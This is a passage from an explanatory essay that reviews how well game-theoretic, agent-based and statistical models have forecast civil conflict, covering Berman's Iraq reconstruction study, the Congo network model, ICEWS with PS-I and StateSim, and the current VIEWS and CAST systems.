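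The model uses detailed data on settlement and violence, and was fitted separately to the pattern of violence across the city in 2001–2004 and in 2005–2009, so matching either period does not test it on new data. Predicting the second period with the settings from the first would test it. But if violence stays in the same neighbourhoods, an old map of attacks might predict it just as well.

Bhavnani and colleagues then simulated several "virtual futures" for Jerusalem, some based on peace proposals. Separating the groups or limiting movement between neighbourhoods generally reduced violence when social distance was large, while integration was more promising when social distance was small. This could explain why studies of other cities disagree about whether mixed neighbourhoods are safer. The results are more speculative as advice about Jerusalem, because dividing the city might itself increase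 hostility between its residents, which would make the settings estimated for the undivided city wrong.

*Game-theoretic agent-based modelling of micro-level conflict*, a study of the war between Islamic State and Kurdish forces, attributes "an unprecedented level of accuracy" in conflict simulations to real-time data. Better data can improve a simulation's starting conditions, but a simulation with many adjustable settings can still match past violence closely for the wrong reasons. Only comparing its forecasts with later events would reveal that.

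### Services and information in Iraq

Bennett's insurgents attack whenever they can and his soldiers always strike back, even when this helps the insurgency. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) assumes that both sides anticipate how civilians will react. American forces in Iraq could defeat almost any group they could find, so they most needed residents to tell them where the insurgents were.

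In their model, the government decides how much to spend on services and how much military effort to make. At the same time, the rebels decide how much violence to attempt against the government. The community then decides whether to inform on them. It has some attachment to the rebels, whose strength only the community knows, and it informs if

attachment to the rebels < value of services + harm from rebel violence.

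The right-hand side is the community's gain from government control, because the community receives the services only if the government is in control and suffers the violence only if the rebels are.

Suppose a community's attachment to the rebels is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, government services are worth 3 to it, and rebel violence does it 2 units of harm. The community informs if its attachment is below 5, the sum of the other two values, so the chance that it informs is 50%. If troops with good information gain control 80% of the time, the government's chance of control is 40%. Raising services to 4 increases the chance of informing to 60% and the chance of control to 48%.

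The rebels then have a reason to hold back. More violence does more damage if it succeeds, but it also makes people more willing to inform on them. If violence at level v is worth v to the rebels when it succeeds, and attempting it reduces their payoff by 0.11v², their best choice is v = 2.0 when services are worth 3 and about 1.8 when services are worth 4. In the full model, the government also adjusts its services and military effort.

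This prediction holds only if services depend on who controls the area. A government can withdraw a clinic's staff if the rebels take over, but it can't take back a road. Berman and colleagues show that if people received all services regardless of who was in control, more spending would no longer reduce violence. In a survey of 210 officers and officials with authority over a similar programme in Afghanistan, 61% said they would stop a project if local support for the insurgents grew.

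They tested the model on 104 Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2008, using 168,730 reports of attacks on American-led and Iraqi forces. They measured services by about $3.1 billion of reconstruction spending, mostly small-scale and nearly all from a fund that let military commanders pay for local projects. The table shows how half-yearly attacks per 100,000 residents changed with each extra dollar spent per resident.

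| Comparison | Change in attacks |
|---|---|
| All districts and periods, without adjustments | +2.1 |
| Changes within each district, 2004–2008 | −1.1 |
| Changes within each district, 2004–2006 | +0.4, indistinguishable from zero |
| Changes within each district, 2007–2008 | −1.6 |
| Projects of up to $50,000, 2004–2008 | −5.3 |
| Larger projects from the same fund, 2004–2008 | −0.8 |

The first figure is positive because commanders spent more in violent places. Berman and colleagues therefore tested whether violence fell when spending rose within the same district, after allowing for the district's existing trend. The model also predicts that spending works better when officials know what residents want. Consistent with this, small projects, which local units could approve themselves, had a larger effect, and spending became more effective in 2007, when troops moved out of large bases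 and into neighbourhoods.

Troop numbers also rose in 2007 and could have caused the improvement. Berman and colleagues found much the same result after leaving out Baghdad, where most of the extra troops went, so the extra troops alone are an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned the projects at random, so commanders may have started small projects where residents were already becoming friendlier. Using first differences and controlling for trends can't fully remove this bias. Most other reconstruction money, about 90% of the total, had no detectable effect on violence.

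The size of the effect is also easy to exaggerate. Berman and colleagues calculate that spending $37 per resident would offset the average level of violence, 58.6 attacks per 100,000 people in half a year. But average spending was only $10.56 per resident, and the best projects probably come first, so each additional dollar might reduce violence by less.

The results give little support to another economic explanation, that people rebel because they have no better way to earn a living. The earlier example of pensions for former soldiers relied on this logic, but Iraqi districts with more unemployment tended to have slightly less violence. One possible reason is that informants are cheaper to recruit where people are poor. Berman and colleagues admit that their data can't rule out that services reduce violence in other ways, such as by winning over local leaders. The effect may not hold in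 other wars either, since *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* concludes that reconstruction in Afghanistan was ineffective.

### Allies and enemies in the Congo

Iraq's rebels count as a single player in that model. The Second Congo War, which began in 1998, involved dozens of armed groups and several foreign armies, and a group's allies could be each other's enemies. König, Rohner and colleagues (2017), in *Networks in Conflict*, model it as a contest for land and resources:

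strength = own effort + β × allies' effort − γ × enemies' effort

payoff = own strength ÷ total strength − own effort.

The total value in dispute is 1, β measures how much allies help a group, and γ measures how much enemies hurt it. Each group chooses its effort to maximise its own payoff, and in equilibrium no group could gain by fighting more or less. A group fights harder when its enemies do, to make up for being weakened, and can fight less when its allies fight more, because their effort strengthens it.

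If every group has the same number of allies and enemies, the solution is simple:

total fighting = 1 ÷ (1 + β × allies − γ × enemies) − 1 ÷ number of groups.

With three groups and no links among them, total fighting is 1 − ⅓ = 0.67. If all three are enemies and γ is 0.1, it rises to 0.92. If all three are allies and β is 0.1, it falls to 0.50. Each group gets a third of the prize in all three cases, so the extra fighting gains them nothing.

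König and colleagues measured effort by the number of clashes involving each of 80 groups in each year from 1998 to 2010. Enemies may fight more in the same years because either side is reacting to the other or because both are reacting to something else. To isolate a group's response to others' fighting, the researchers used the weather where its allies and enemies operated. If unusual weather makes a group's enemies fight more, and the group then fights more too, the enemies' fighting is probably the cause. This assumes that the weather there doesn't affect the group in other ways, such as by raising food prices throughout the region.

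The estimates had the signs the model predicts. Groups fought more when their enemies did and less when their allies did, while fighting by neutral groups had no effect. The researchers then used these estimates to simulate interventions:

| Intervention | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| Remove all foreign groups, with other alliances and enmities unchanged | Fighting falls by 27% |
| Remove all foreign groups, and let the others change sides | Fighting falls by 41% |
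| Arms embargoes that make fighting costlier for some groups | Little effect, because other groups fight more |
| Reconcile selected enemies | Can reduce fighting by more than the clashes between those enemies |

The gap between 27% and 41% shows how much the result depends on what happens to alliances after an intervention. That can't be predicted from wartime alliances alone, so König and colleagues added a second model of how groups choose allies. Nobody has removed all the foreign groups from the Congo, so both figures are estimates of what would have happened, and events haven't tested them.

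The contest model also assumes there is a war. Groups can choose how hard to fight, but they can't agree to divide the land in proportion to their strength and save the resources they would spend fighting. Berman and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, noting that violence in their model implies that something prevents the government and rebels from striking a binding bargain. So neither study is much help in predicting where the next civil war will begin.

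### Past violence as a forecast

The Iraqi data show that estimating an effect can be very different from forecasting. The number of attacks in a district during one half-year accounted for 72% of the variation in attacks in the next. Adding the districts' sectarian make-up, economic conditions and the year raised this only to 77%. A forecaster could have worked out most of which districts would be dangerous from the previous half-year's attacks, without any theory of why people inform on insurgents.

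But no one could have predicted the most important change from the map. When tribal leaders in Anbar turned against al-Qaeda in 2006, some of them also began to share information with American forces. Violence in Sunni areas began to fall steeply that October, before the surge. Berman and colleagues treat this change as a drop in residents' attachment to the rebels that came from outside their model. Their theory explains why attacks would fall once people were willing to share information, but to forecast the fall, someone would have had to foresee what the tribal leaders would decide.

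## How well did simulated countries forecast rebellion and insurgency?

Anbar's turn against al-Qaeda required both tribal leaders to organise it and followers willing to join them. A simulation of a whole country is meant to include both groups. In the late 2000s ICEWS, the US military's crisis-forecasting programme, funded two such simulations from the University of Pennsylvania and tested them on events in Asia. In one, the political scientist Ian Lustick modelled how political identities spread through a population. In the other, the engineer Barry Silverman modelled how faction leaders make decisions.

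### Countries made of identities

Lustick's software, PS-I (short for Political Science-Identity), represents a country as a grid of agents. Each agent has a repertoire of identities, such as Muslim, southerner, farmer or royalist, and displays one of them at a time. In every round it compares the identities its neighbours display, taking into account each identity's bias, a number for how much current events favour it. If another identity in the repertoire gains a large enough lead, the agent switches to it.

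Suppose a Thai agent displays "farmer" and has eight neighbours. Three display "farmer", four display "Red Shirt" (the movement that supported the deposed prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra) and one displays "royalist". In a simplified version with invented numbers,

score = neighbours displaying the identity + 1 if the agent already displays it + bias.

If the bias is 0 for farmers and 1 for Red Shirts, the farmer score is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 and the Red Shirt score is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. An agent that switches only when the lead is at least two stays a farmer. If an army crackdown raises the Red Shirts' bias to 2, their score rises to 6 and the agent joins them. Each of its neighbours then has one more Red Shirt nearby, so the change can spread, much as rebellion does in Epstein's model. Influential agents, such as local politicians, count as more than one neighbour.

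*From theory to simulation* (Lustick, Alcorn and colleagues, 2012) links the identities agents display to rebellion through a module called the Dynamic Political Hierarchy, which draws on theories of cross-cutting cleavages, nested institutions and dynamic loyalties. Cleavages are cross-cutting when they divide people along different lines, so that a southern Muslim might share an occupation with a northern Buddhist in government. Institutions are nested in that people can oppose a cabinet but accept the constitution, or reject the constitution but accept the state. Loyalties are dynamic in that they can change during a run. An agent with some tie to the governing group has a reason to work through legal channels, while one with no such tie is more likely to turn to violence.

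To get a forecast, the researchers run the model many times with small random disturbances. If an insurgency appears in 300 of 1,000 runs, its forecast probability is 30%. The sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but this doesn't account for errors in the model's assumptions. If the experts misjudged the army's loyalty to the government, for example, all 1,000 runs contain the same mistake.

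PS-I contains almost no game theory. Its agents react to what their neighbours are doing now and don't anticipate what others will do next. In a separate experiment, Reichert, Garces and Lustick (2014) adapted Fearon's bargaining theory, letting two simulated populations negotiate to avoid a damaging war. War sometimes broke out because neither side had perfect information. The experiment was a study of the theory and made no forecast about a country.

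### Leaders with values and grievances

The basic unit of Silverman's models is the faction. In *Modeling Factions for ‘Effects Based Operations’* (Silverman, Bharathy and colleagues, 2007), each faction has a leader, loyal and fringe followers, and stocks of economic resources, security forces and political support. A leader can threaten another faction, propose a merger, attack its forces or its economy, or invest in an ally. Followers can vote for their leader, protest, fight for the opposition or leave. A leader who strays too far from what the followers want loses political support, and with it potential recruits.

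Silverman, Silverman and colleagues (2020), in *StateSim*, describe the later version of the software and contrast two kinds of leader. A conventional rational leader values an action at

resources not in dispute + resources at stake − cost of the action.

A StateSim leader also subtracts a term for changes in relationships and adds the action's emotional value. Suppose a leader has 40 units of undisputed resources, and attacking a rival would win 10 more but use up 6. The material payoff from attacking is 44, compared with 40 for doing nothing, so a conventional leader attacks. If the attack also does 5 units of damage to relationships and has an emotional value of -2 because it offends the leader's principles, the payoff falls to 37 and a StateSim leader holds back. If the leader instead has a grievance against the rival and gets 8 units of satisfaction from attacking, the payoff is 47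 after the same damage to relationships.

The emotional value comes from three sets of weighted values: short-term goals, standards about acceptable methods, and long-term preferences about the world. Silverman's team sets many of the weights using the method of Margaret Hermann, a political psychologist who studied 122 national leaders. Her method scores leaders on traits such as distrust and need for power by analysing what they say in interviews. In the 2007 version, each agent had about 600 behavioural parameters. Having so many parameters makes the agents more lifelike, but it also gives the modeller many ways to fit a simulation to a country's past.

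Silverman and colleagues call their approach behavioural or sociological game theory. It has the players, actions and payoffs of a game, but the leaders don't work out an equilibrium, and they couldn't because there are too many combinations of actions. With nine possible actions towards each of three other leaders, a leader has 9³ = 729 combinations to choose from, and the other three together have 729³, or about 387 million. A complete strategy would specify a response to each of those. StateSim's standard leaders look only one step ahead, so they would miss most commitment problems, as the players in Bueno de Mesquita's newer model do. By 2020 Silverman's team had added leaders who plan campaigns over several steps, but was still testing them.

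The team justifies moving away from standard game theory by citing Armstrong's conclusion that it predicts conflicts about as well as chance. But the experiments behind that conclusion tested game theorists making quick judgements, not computer models built with country experts.

### The ICEWS competition

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) budgeted about $40 million for ICEWS from 2007 to 2011. The programme began with a competition among several contractors. Lockheed Martin (2007) announced that it had a 15-month, $1.3 million contract for its share of the first phase, and that the system would predict crises with more than 80% accuracy. Sean O'Brien, who led the programme, described the results in *Crisis Early Warning and Decision Support* (2010).

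The test covered 29 countries in the Asia-Pacific region. The teams built their models with data from 1998 to 2004, then forecast events in 2005 and 2006, for which DARPA had held back the data. To pass, a team needed 80% accuracy, 80% recall and 70% precision. The precision requirement was lower than the 75% target that Schrodt gives for the programme.

A probability of at least two thirds counted as a forecast that the event would happen, and one between one third and two thirds counted as no forecast. Whether a model passes can depend on how the scorers treat this middle band. Suppose ten crises occur among 100 cases. A model gives eight cases a probability of at least two thirds, and six of them turn out to be crises. Another three crises are among ten cases in the middle band, and the last is among the 82 cases with lower probabilities. If the scorers leave out the middle band, recall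 is 6 out of 7, or 86%, and the model passes. If they count its three crises as missed, recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the model fails. Precision is 75% either way.

Only Lockheed Martin's team passed. It combined six modelling systems, including PS-I, Silverman's faction model and several kinds of statistical model. The team reached the required levels for rebellion, insurgency and ethnic or religious violence. ICEWS also forecast international crises and domestic political crises. In a 2015 paper, Garces, Lustick and Levey wrote that domestic political crises remained hard to define, and proposed narrowing the category to protests that seriously threaten those in power.

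This was a much stricter test than Senturion's, because an outside agency set the events, the period and the passing marks. But the researchers made their forecasts after the events, so they could already know what had happened in 2005 and 2006 even though DARPA withheld its data for those years. Anyone who followed Thailand, for example, knew that the army had overthrown Thaksin in September 2006. This is a bigger problem for agent-based models than for regressions, because experts set many of an agent's parameter values by hand, and knowing the outcome can influence their choices.

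The choice of countries also made high accuracy easy to reach. The 29 countries included Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore, where a forecaster could safely rule out rebellion and insurgency. They also included India and the Philippines, where communist insurgents had been fighting for decades. A forecaster could do well by assuming that nothing would change in either group.

The difficult task was to forecast changes. The separatist war in the Indonesian province of Aceh ended in August 2005, Sri Lanka's civil war resumed on a large scale in mid-2006, and Nepal's Maoist insurgents signed a peace agreement in November 2006. A two-year test contains only a few such changes, so a model could miss most of them and still pass. The test would have been harder to pass if DARPA had scored changes separately or required models to beat the no-change rule.

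### What did the agent-based models add?

A combination can pass because of one good component, so its success is little evidence that the others work. Among agent-based models, StateSim has the clearest score of its own. Silverman's team hired country experts to build models of Thailand, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam, using data from 2002 and 2003. Another contractor ran the four models for each of the 12 quarters from 2004 to 2006 to forecast five kinds of event, such as rebellions and coups, which made 240 forecasts in total.

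The percentages that Silverman and colleagues report imply about 51 events. StateSim issued about 63 warnings, of which about 43 were right and 20 were false alarms, and it missed about eight events. The table compares its results with those of a forecaster who always predicts no event.

| Measure | StateSim | Always "no event" | Level required in the ICEWS competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 79% | 80% |
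| Recall | 84% | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | 68% | undefined | 70% |

StateSim did much better than never issuing a warning, and it came within two points of passing on all three measures, although the competition used different years and many more countries. It did worse than the statistical teams. Silverman and colleagues sensibly conclude that analysts should forecast instability with statistical models, and build a StateSim model only to understand the instability or explore responses to it.

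A better baseline for comparison would be a rule that predicts each country's situation will stay as it was at the end of 2003. That rule would have missed the revival of the separatist rebellion in southern Thailand, which began with a raid on an army depot in January 2004. The totals don't show whether StateSim predicted the revival. If it did, that would be stronger evidence of forecasting skill than dozens of correct forecasts that Vietnam would stay calm.

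Each of the 240 forecasts averaged only 12 runs, which adds a good deal of noise. Suppose an event would occur in 60% of runs if the team ran the model thousands of times. That is below the two-thirds threshold, but the event has a 44% chance of occurring in at least eight of 12 runs and so counting as a forecast. Lustick's large batches of runs avoid this problem.

StateSim covered four of the 29 countries, so it can't have contributed much to the overall result. PS-I's contribution is harder to judge. Measuring it directly would mean removing PS-I from the combination and scoring the forecasts again.

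A weaker model can still improve a combined forecast if its mistakes differ from those of the other models. For the same reason, the average of several experts' forecasts is often more accurate than any one of them. An agent-based model that relies on knowledge of a country's factions might reveal a danger that counts of news reports don't. *ICEWS Publications*, Lockheed Martin's annotated list of the project's research, includes two methods for combining forecasts.

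One of these, by Montgomery, Ward and Hollenbach, is a form of Bayesian model averaging. It averages the models' probabilities, weighting each model by its past performance. Suppose a statistical model has a weight of 0.8 and gives a rebellion a probability of 0.70, while an agent-based model has a weight of 0.2 and gives it 0.50. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, just too low to count as a forecast under the competition's rule. A model with a small weight can still change the result in borderline cases. If the agent-based model gave 0.60, the combined probability would be 0.68, which would count.

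The other method, from the company Innovative Decisions, uses a Bayesian network, which estimates the probability of a crisis from how often one followed each pattern of forecasts in the past. If both models forecast a crisis 20 times and one followed 18 times, the network would give a probability of about 90% the next time both forecast one. If only the statistical model forecast a crisis on another 20 occasions and one followed ten times, it would give about 50%. This method can account for two models being reliable only when they agree. But six models that each forecast either a crisis or no crisis can produce 64 patterns, and many of those would rarely or never have occurred in seven years of data. The network therefore needs simplifying assumptions about how the models depend on one another.

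### Statistical models as rivals

One of the statistical teams, led by Michael Ward at Duke University, published enough detail to show what kind of models the agent-based ones were competing with. Its later models covered the same number of countries month by month and forecast three months ahead. They combined news reports with data on elections, national income, ethnic groups excluded from power and events in nearby countries. Software extracted events from more than 200 news sources. Over 70% of the events it recorded were correct, compared with about 80% for human coders at their best.

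The rebellion model measures tension by counting reports in which the government and opposition demand, disapprove, reject or threaten. In the model, the effect of these words can depend on how many ethnic groups are shut out of power. Ward and colleagues found that hostile words were most likely to lead to rebellion when one or two groups were excluded. They suggest that people can settle disputes through politics when no groups are excluded, and that excluded groups find it hard to coordinate when there are many of them.

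The insurgency model uses the share of the population excluded from power, the number of excluded groups, recent dissident attacks, and nearby insurgencies. It doesn't model bargaining or individual leaders' decisions, although theories of collective action influenced the choice of variables.

The table gives the scores on data that the researchers didn't use to estimate the models. Always forecasting the base rate p gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), so the last column shows the base rate at which this would match the model's score. If the event was more common than that, the model did better.

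| Event | AUC | Brier score | Base rate at which a constant forecast would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 0.95 | 0.08 | 9% |
| Insurgency | 0.95 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Ethnic or religious violence | 0.92 | 0.07 | 8% |
| Domestic political crisis | 0.96 | 0.06 | 6% |
| International crisis | 0.98 | 0.03 | 3% |

The AUCs are far above the 0.8 that Schrodt considers typical of forecasts 6 to 24 months ahead. One likely reason is the shorter horizon. Another is that conflicts persist, and the insurgency model includes a separate baseline risk for each country, which can capture which countries usually have an insurgency. If a country's status differed from its status three months earlier in 3% of cases, always predicting no change would give a Brier score of 0.03, half the model's 0.06. The models' usefulness for predicting outbreaks therefore depends on how they perform in the months when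 a country's status changes.

Ward and colleagues recognised another problem with their scores, which they call "second-order over-fitting". They had adjusted their models until the models performed well on both the data used to estimate them and the data set aside for testing, so the test data no longer provided an independent test. To avoid this, they forecast insurgencies in the first three months of 2011 and compared the forecasts with data that arrived after they had finished the model.

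The model predicted the highest risks for India and the Philippines, and both had insurgencies. It also predicted high risks for Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia, which had no insurgency under the programme's definition. The researchers were lenient about these three because each had some insurgent activity, and counted only Nepal as a real false alarm. Nepal's Maoists had stopped fighting in 2006, but the model had learned from data that began in 2001, which may explain the mistake. The researchers describe only Cambodia as a miss. It had a single recorded event, which they suspect was a border clash with Thailand that the coding software had misclassified.

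This test was fairer than the one behind the scores in the table, but few new insurgencies begin within three months. The successes in India and the Philippines are weak evidence of forecasting skill, since both insurgencies were decades old.

The team also combined the five separate forecasts to calculate the risk of any crisis. The formula assumes that the crises occur independently, so if each kind has a 25% probability, it gives 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. But the same troubled countries tend to have several kinds at once, and if the five always occurred together, the probability would be 25%. The researchers acknowledge that the combined forecasts were generally too high.

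### From Asia to the world

The US Pacific and Southern Commands tried out ICEWS in 2010 and 2011. *Wired* criticised it in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia. *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on the Predictive Heuristics blog by Ward's research group, replies that the project covered only Asia at the time. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show whether the same methods would have done any better in Tunisia.

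The Office of Naval Research took over the funding and paid for a worldwide version. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Lockheed Martin and its partners eventually built 100 models for 177 countries. Lustick's consulting company was still one of the partners. In 2020, however, Silverman and colleagues wrote that an ensemble of statistical models produced the ICEWS forecasts. The programme's public event data ended in April 2023, when POLECAT replaced it.

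Silverman and colleagues also say that many ICEWS forecasts were "well over 90%" accurate in DARPA's trials, and Lockheed Martin advertises more than 90% accuracy for iCAST, its later system. Such figures are weak evidence by themselves. Tikuisis and colleagues' statistical model usually exceeded 90% accuracy too, but they considered it too unreliable for practical use. The ICEWS competition was more informative because it also required high precision and recall.

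### Thailand, Bangladesh and Egypt

Lustick's group published some forecasts while much of the period they covered was still to come. In September 2010, Lustick and colleagues presented a paper forecasting major political events in Thailand from August 2010 to July 2011. *VirThai*, which Alcorn, Garces and Hicken presented in March 2011, gave forecasts for the whole of 2011. Both sets of forecasts were drawn from large batches of simulated futures.

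One country in one year can't test these probabilities very well. Thailand had no coup in 2011, and in July Thaksin's sister Yingluck Shinawatra led her party to victory in an election. If one model had given a coup a 30% probability and another 5%, the second would have had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0025 compared with 0.09. But a year without a coup is the more likely result even if the true risk is 30%. The researchers would need many forecasts, for many countries, to find out whether events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

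In the summer of 2013 Lustick's team modelled Bangladesh on a newer platform, the Virtual Strategic Analysis and Forecasting Tool (V-SAFT), to help the US government decide on its policy before an election there. The main opposition party boycotted the vote in January 2014, and more than half of the seats had only one candidate. The team later released the model, its output and the code for analysing the results. Outsiders can study how the model works, but they can't reproduce the exact results without the larger system in which the team ran it. The government's use of the model doesn't show that the advice drawn from it was sound, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different American policy.

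The Egyptian case is weaker as a forecast. After the army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, Garces, Reichert and Lustick used their Virtual Egypt model to study the takeover as an example of a rare event. They chose it because it had already happened, so the study tests whether the model could produce a takeover, not whether it predicted one. The same group issued quarterly reports on its country models, with forecasts, from August 2012 to December 2013. A high probability of a coup in a report from before July 2013 would be much better evidence.

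A retrospective study can still be useful. If the army takes power in 20 of 1,000 simulated futures, researchers can look for what those 20 have in common, such as a split among the president's supporters. An analyst could then watch for that split in the real country. But the 2% estimate is almost impossible to check, because telling a true risk of 2% from one of 1% would take something like 1,000 separate cases. Those should contain about 20 coups if the risk is 2% and ten if it is 1%.

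Two specialists on Egypt and Southeast Asia also reviewed the V-SAFT models and found the approach compelling. Specialists can spot absurd assumptions, but their approval doesn't measure accuracy, since experts' own forecasts tend to do poorly. Alcorn, Garces and Lustick compared the models with week-to-week changes in hostility in six countries, including Bangladesh, Egypt and Thailand. This is a more demanding test because a model can't match weekly changes just by distinguishing usually violent countries from peaceful ones.

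### A simulated prime minister

StateSim's best-known success outside the competition also concerns Thailand. Silverman's team built a model of the prime minister and compared its behaviour with his real actions towards a rebel group during the southern insurgency in 2004. They sorted the actions into attacks, neutral actions and friendly ones, then calculated a statistic called mutual entropy. They had decided in advance to reject the hypothesis that the two sets of actions differed if the value was below 1. It was 0.045, and they concluded that the actions were "identical".

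That conclusion doesn't follow. A test can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because there is too little data to detect it. Suppose the real prime minister attacked on six of ten occasions and the simulated one on four of ten. A standard significance test would find no reliable difference, even though the real one attacked 50% more often. If those were their true rates, researchers would need nearly 100 actions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To show that two sets of actions are similar, researchers have to state how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

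The threshold of 1 may not be a meaningful test. Mutual entropy usually measures, in bits, how much one fact reveals about another. If the facts here are the kind of action taken and whether the real or the simulated prime minister took it, the statistic can't exceed 1, because one bit is enough to distinguish two sources. Any simulation would then pass unless the real and simulated prime ministers had no kind of action in common.

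On this reading, even 0.045 could reflect a substantial difference between the real and simulated prime ministers. If the real one attacked five times out of eight and the simulated one three times out of eight, and all their other actions were neutral, the statistic would be 0.046. Matching proportions also wouldn't show that the simulated prime minister attacked at the right times.

A simple baseline would help here too. Thaksin's government imposed martial law in parts of the south in January 2004, and 78 detainees died in army trucks that October after a protest at Tak Bai. A forecaster who assumed Thaksin would keep using force might have matched his actions fairly well without modelling his personality.

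Silverman and colleagues also describe a training system for the US Army that used StateSim to simulate part of Afghanistan, with 100,000 inhabitants and about 150 insurgents. The system passed three-day acceptance tests at seven army schools. The team compares these to a Turing test because users judged whether the agents behaved like real people. Believable opponents are useful for training officers, but passing these tests doesn't show that the system can forecast what real insurgents will do.

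### The argument for simulating history

Lustick later co-wrote *The simulation manifesto* (2021) with Tetlock, who had doubted what Bueno de Mesquita's success rate proved. They argue that forecasting by "brute-force empiricism", or collecting ever more data and searching it for patterns, has limits. Good forecasters often start from an outside view, asking how often something happened in similar cases before considering the details of the present one. But history provides few similar cases for many important questions, and none for some. Lustick and Tetlock propose creating more cases by simulating many possible pasts and futures, and treating the real world as one sample from that set.

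Lustick used a simulation to estimate how likely Punjab, Pakistan's dominant province, was to secede from the rest of the country. Secession is rare, especially by a country's core, so there are almost no past cases on which to base a statistical model. A simulation can at least show which combinations of events would lead to such a secession according to existing theories.

Researchers can also trace each simulated future back from an outbreak of violence to the events that caused it. Lustick and colleagues argue that their method therefore combines prediction with explanation, unlike statistical approaches. A commander who learns that the risk of rebellion is 40% may well ask what would reduce it, and regression coefficients often can't be relied on to show that.

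However, simulated cases only show what the modeller's assumptions imply, so they aren't evidence about the world in the way that historical cases are. If 30 of 100 simulated Pakistans break up, the assumptions imply about a 30% chance of a breakup, but the real chance could be very different. Running the model another 10,000 times would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't make the assumptions more accurate. Researchers can likewise be certain why a rebellion began in their simulation and still be wrong about why one would begin in Pakistan.

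Lustick and Tetlock could reply that every forecast of an unprecedented event depends on assumptions, and that a simulation, unlike an expert's intuition, makes them explicit. This is a good reason to use simulations to think through possibilities, but a weaker reason to trust the probabilities they produce. Those probabilities need testing on events common enough to count. If a model gives each of 100 independent events a 20% chance, about 20 should occur. If only ten did, the model probably exaggerated the risk, because chance alone would rarely produce so few. A good record on common events would make the model's estimates for rare ones more credible, though not certain, because rare events may have different causes.

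Simulations are most attractive for what-if questions, whose answers are also the hardest to check. One study simulated the departure of foreign troops from the Afghan provinces of Kandahar and Kunduz. In another, the group used a model of Syria to estimate whether fewer civilians would have died between 2011 and 2014 if Western governments had united behind the rebels of the Free Syrian Army, or if the United States had struck President Bashar al-Assad's forces in 2013. Neither of the Syrian alternatives happened, so the answers about them can't be confirmed.

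StateSim's lower forecasting score doesn't show that its advice on such questions is worse than a statistical model's. A statistical model can forecast well by predicting that violence will continue where it has already occurred, without representing what would stop it. A model that represents the causes correctly could forecast less accurately and still be a better guide to policy. Researchers could test this by using simulations to predict the effects of measures that governments are about to introduce in some districts but not others, such as small reconstruction projects like those in Iraq, and then comparing the predictions with the measured effects.

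## How well is civil conflict forecast now, and what do models of strategy add?

The statistical teams outscored StateSim in ICEWS, and the leading public systems of 2026 are statistical too. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths. The Conflict Alert System (CAST), from the non-profit conflict monitor ACLED, forecasts violent events. Both have users in the United Nations, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). Neither system calculates what a government or a rebel group would gain by fighting.

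### VIEWS and CAST

VIEWS forecasts how many people will die each month in state-based armed conflict, up to three years ahead. VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines state-based conflict as armed conflict over government or territory in which at least one side is a state. This includes insurgencies, separatist rebellions and wars between states, but not massacres of unarmed civilians or fighting between militias. The inputs to the forecasts include past violence, economic and climate data, geography and political institutions. PRIO lists national forecasts, as well as forecasts for squares 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East.

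The table compares some of PRIO's forecasts for 2026, published in late 2025, with the deaths recorded in 2025 up to that point.

| Conflict | Deaths recorded in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast as a share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 | 47% |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 | 55% |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 | 60% |

All three forecasts are far below the 2025 figures, even though those figures don't cover the whole year. PRIO says that VIEWS tends to be conservative, and that the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 explains part of the fall for Palestine and Israel. Averaging over possible outcomes also lowers the forecasts. If a war is equally likely to kill 60,000 people next year or to end at once, the mean forecast is 30,000, which will be off by 30,000 either way.

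The forecast for Sudan more than doubled in a month. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary army, had captured the city of El Fasher in late October 2025 and killed large numbers of people there, so much of the increase probably reflected violence that had already happened.

PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly forecast seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. It doesn't report how many the previous year's list would have gotten right. That list would probably have done well too, because large wars usually last for years. The countries VIEWS missed matter more to an aid agency than the ones it forecast correctly, because anyone could expect deaths in Ukraine without a model.

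CAST has a shorter horizon. Every week it forecasts the number of battles, of bombings and other remote attacks, and of attacks on civilians in each of the next six four-week periods, for provinces, countries and the world. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes a model made of decision trees, which sort cases by questions such as whether a province had more than five battles in the previous period. The program adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

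The program forecasts each level separately, so the numbers may not add up. If it predicts 10, 20 and 30 battles in a country's three provinces but 66 nationally, it changes the figures as little as it can until they agree, for example to 11, 21 and 32 in the provinces and 64 nationally.

CAST also gives a low and a high figure, based on its past errors. If 95% of past outcomes fell between 8 below the forecast and 15 above it, a forecast of 20 battles gets a range of 12 to 35. This method accounts for every kind of error the model has made before, but not for an event unlike any in the data, which begin in 2018. Bueno de Mesquita's ranges show only how much his forecasts change when the experts' scores change.

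Some of CAST's inputs describe the armed groups. One measures how concentrated the violence is among them. It is 0.5 if two groups each account for half of the events, and 0.1 if ten groups each account for a tenth. Others record which types of group fought each other and whether any parties signed an agreement in the past six months. The trees can capture a tendency for violence to rise or fall after agreements, but they don't model why a party would keep or break one.

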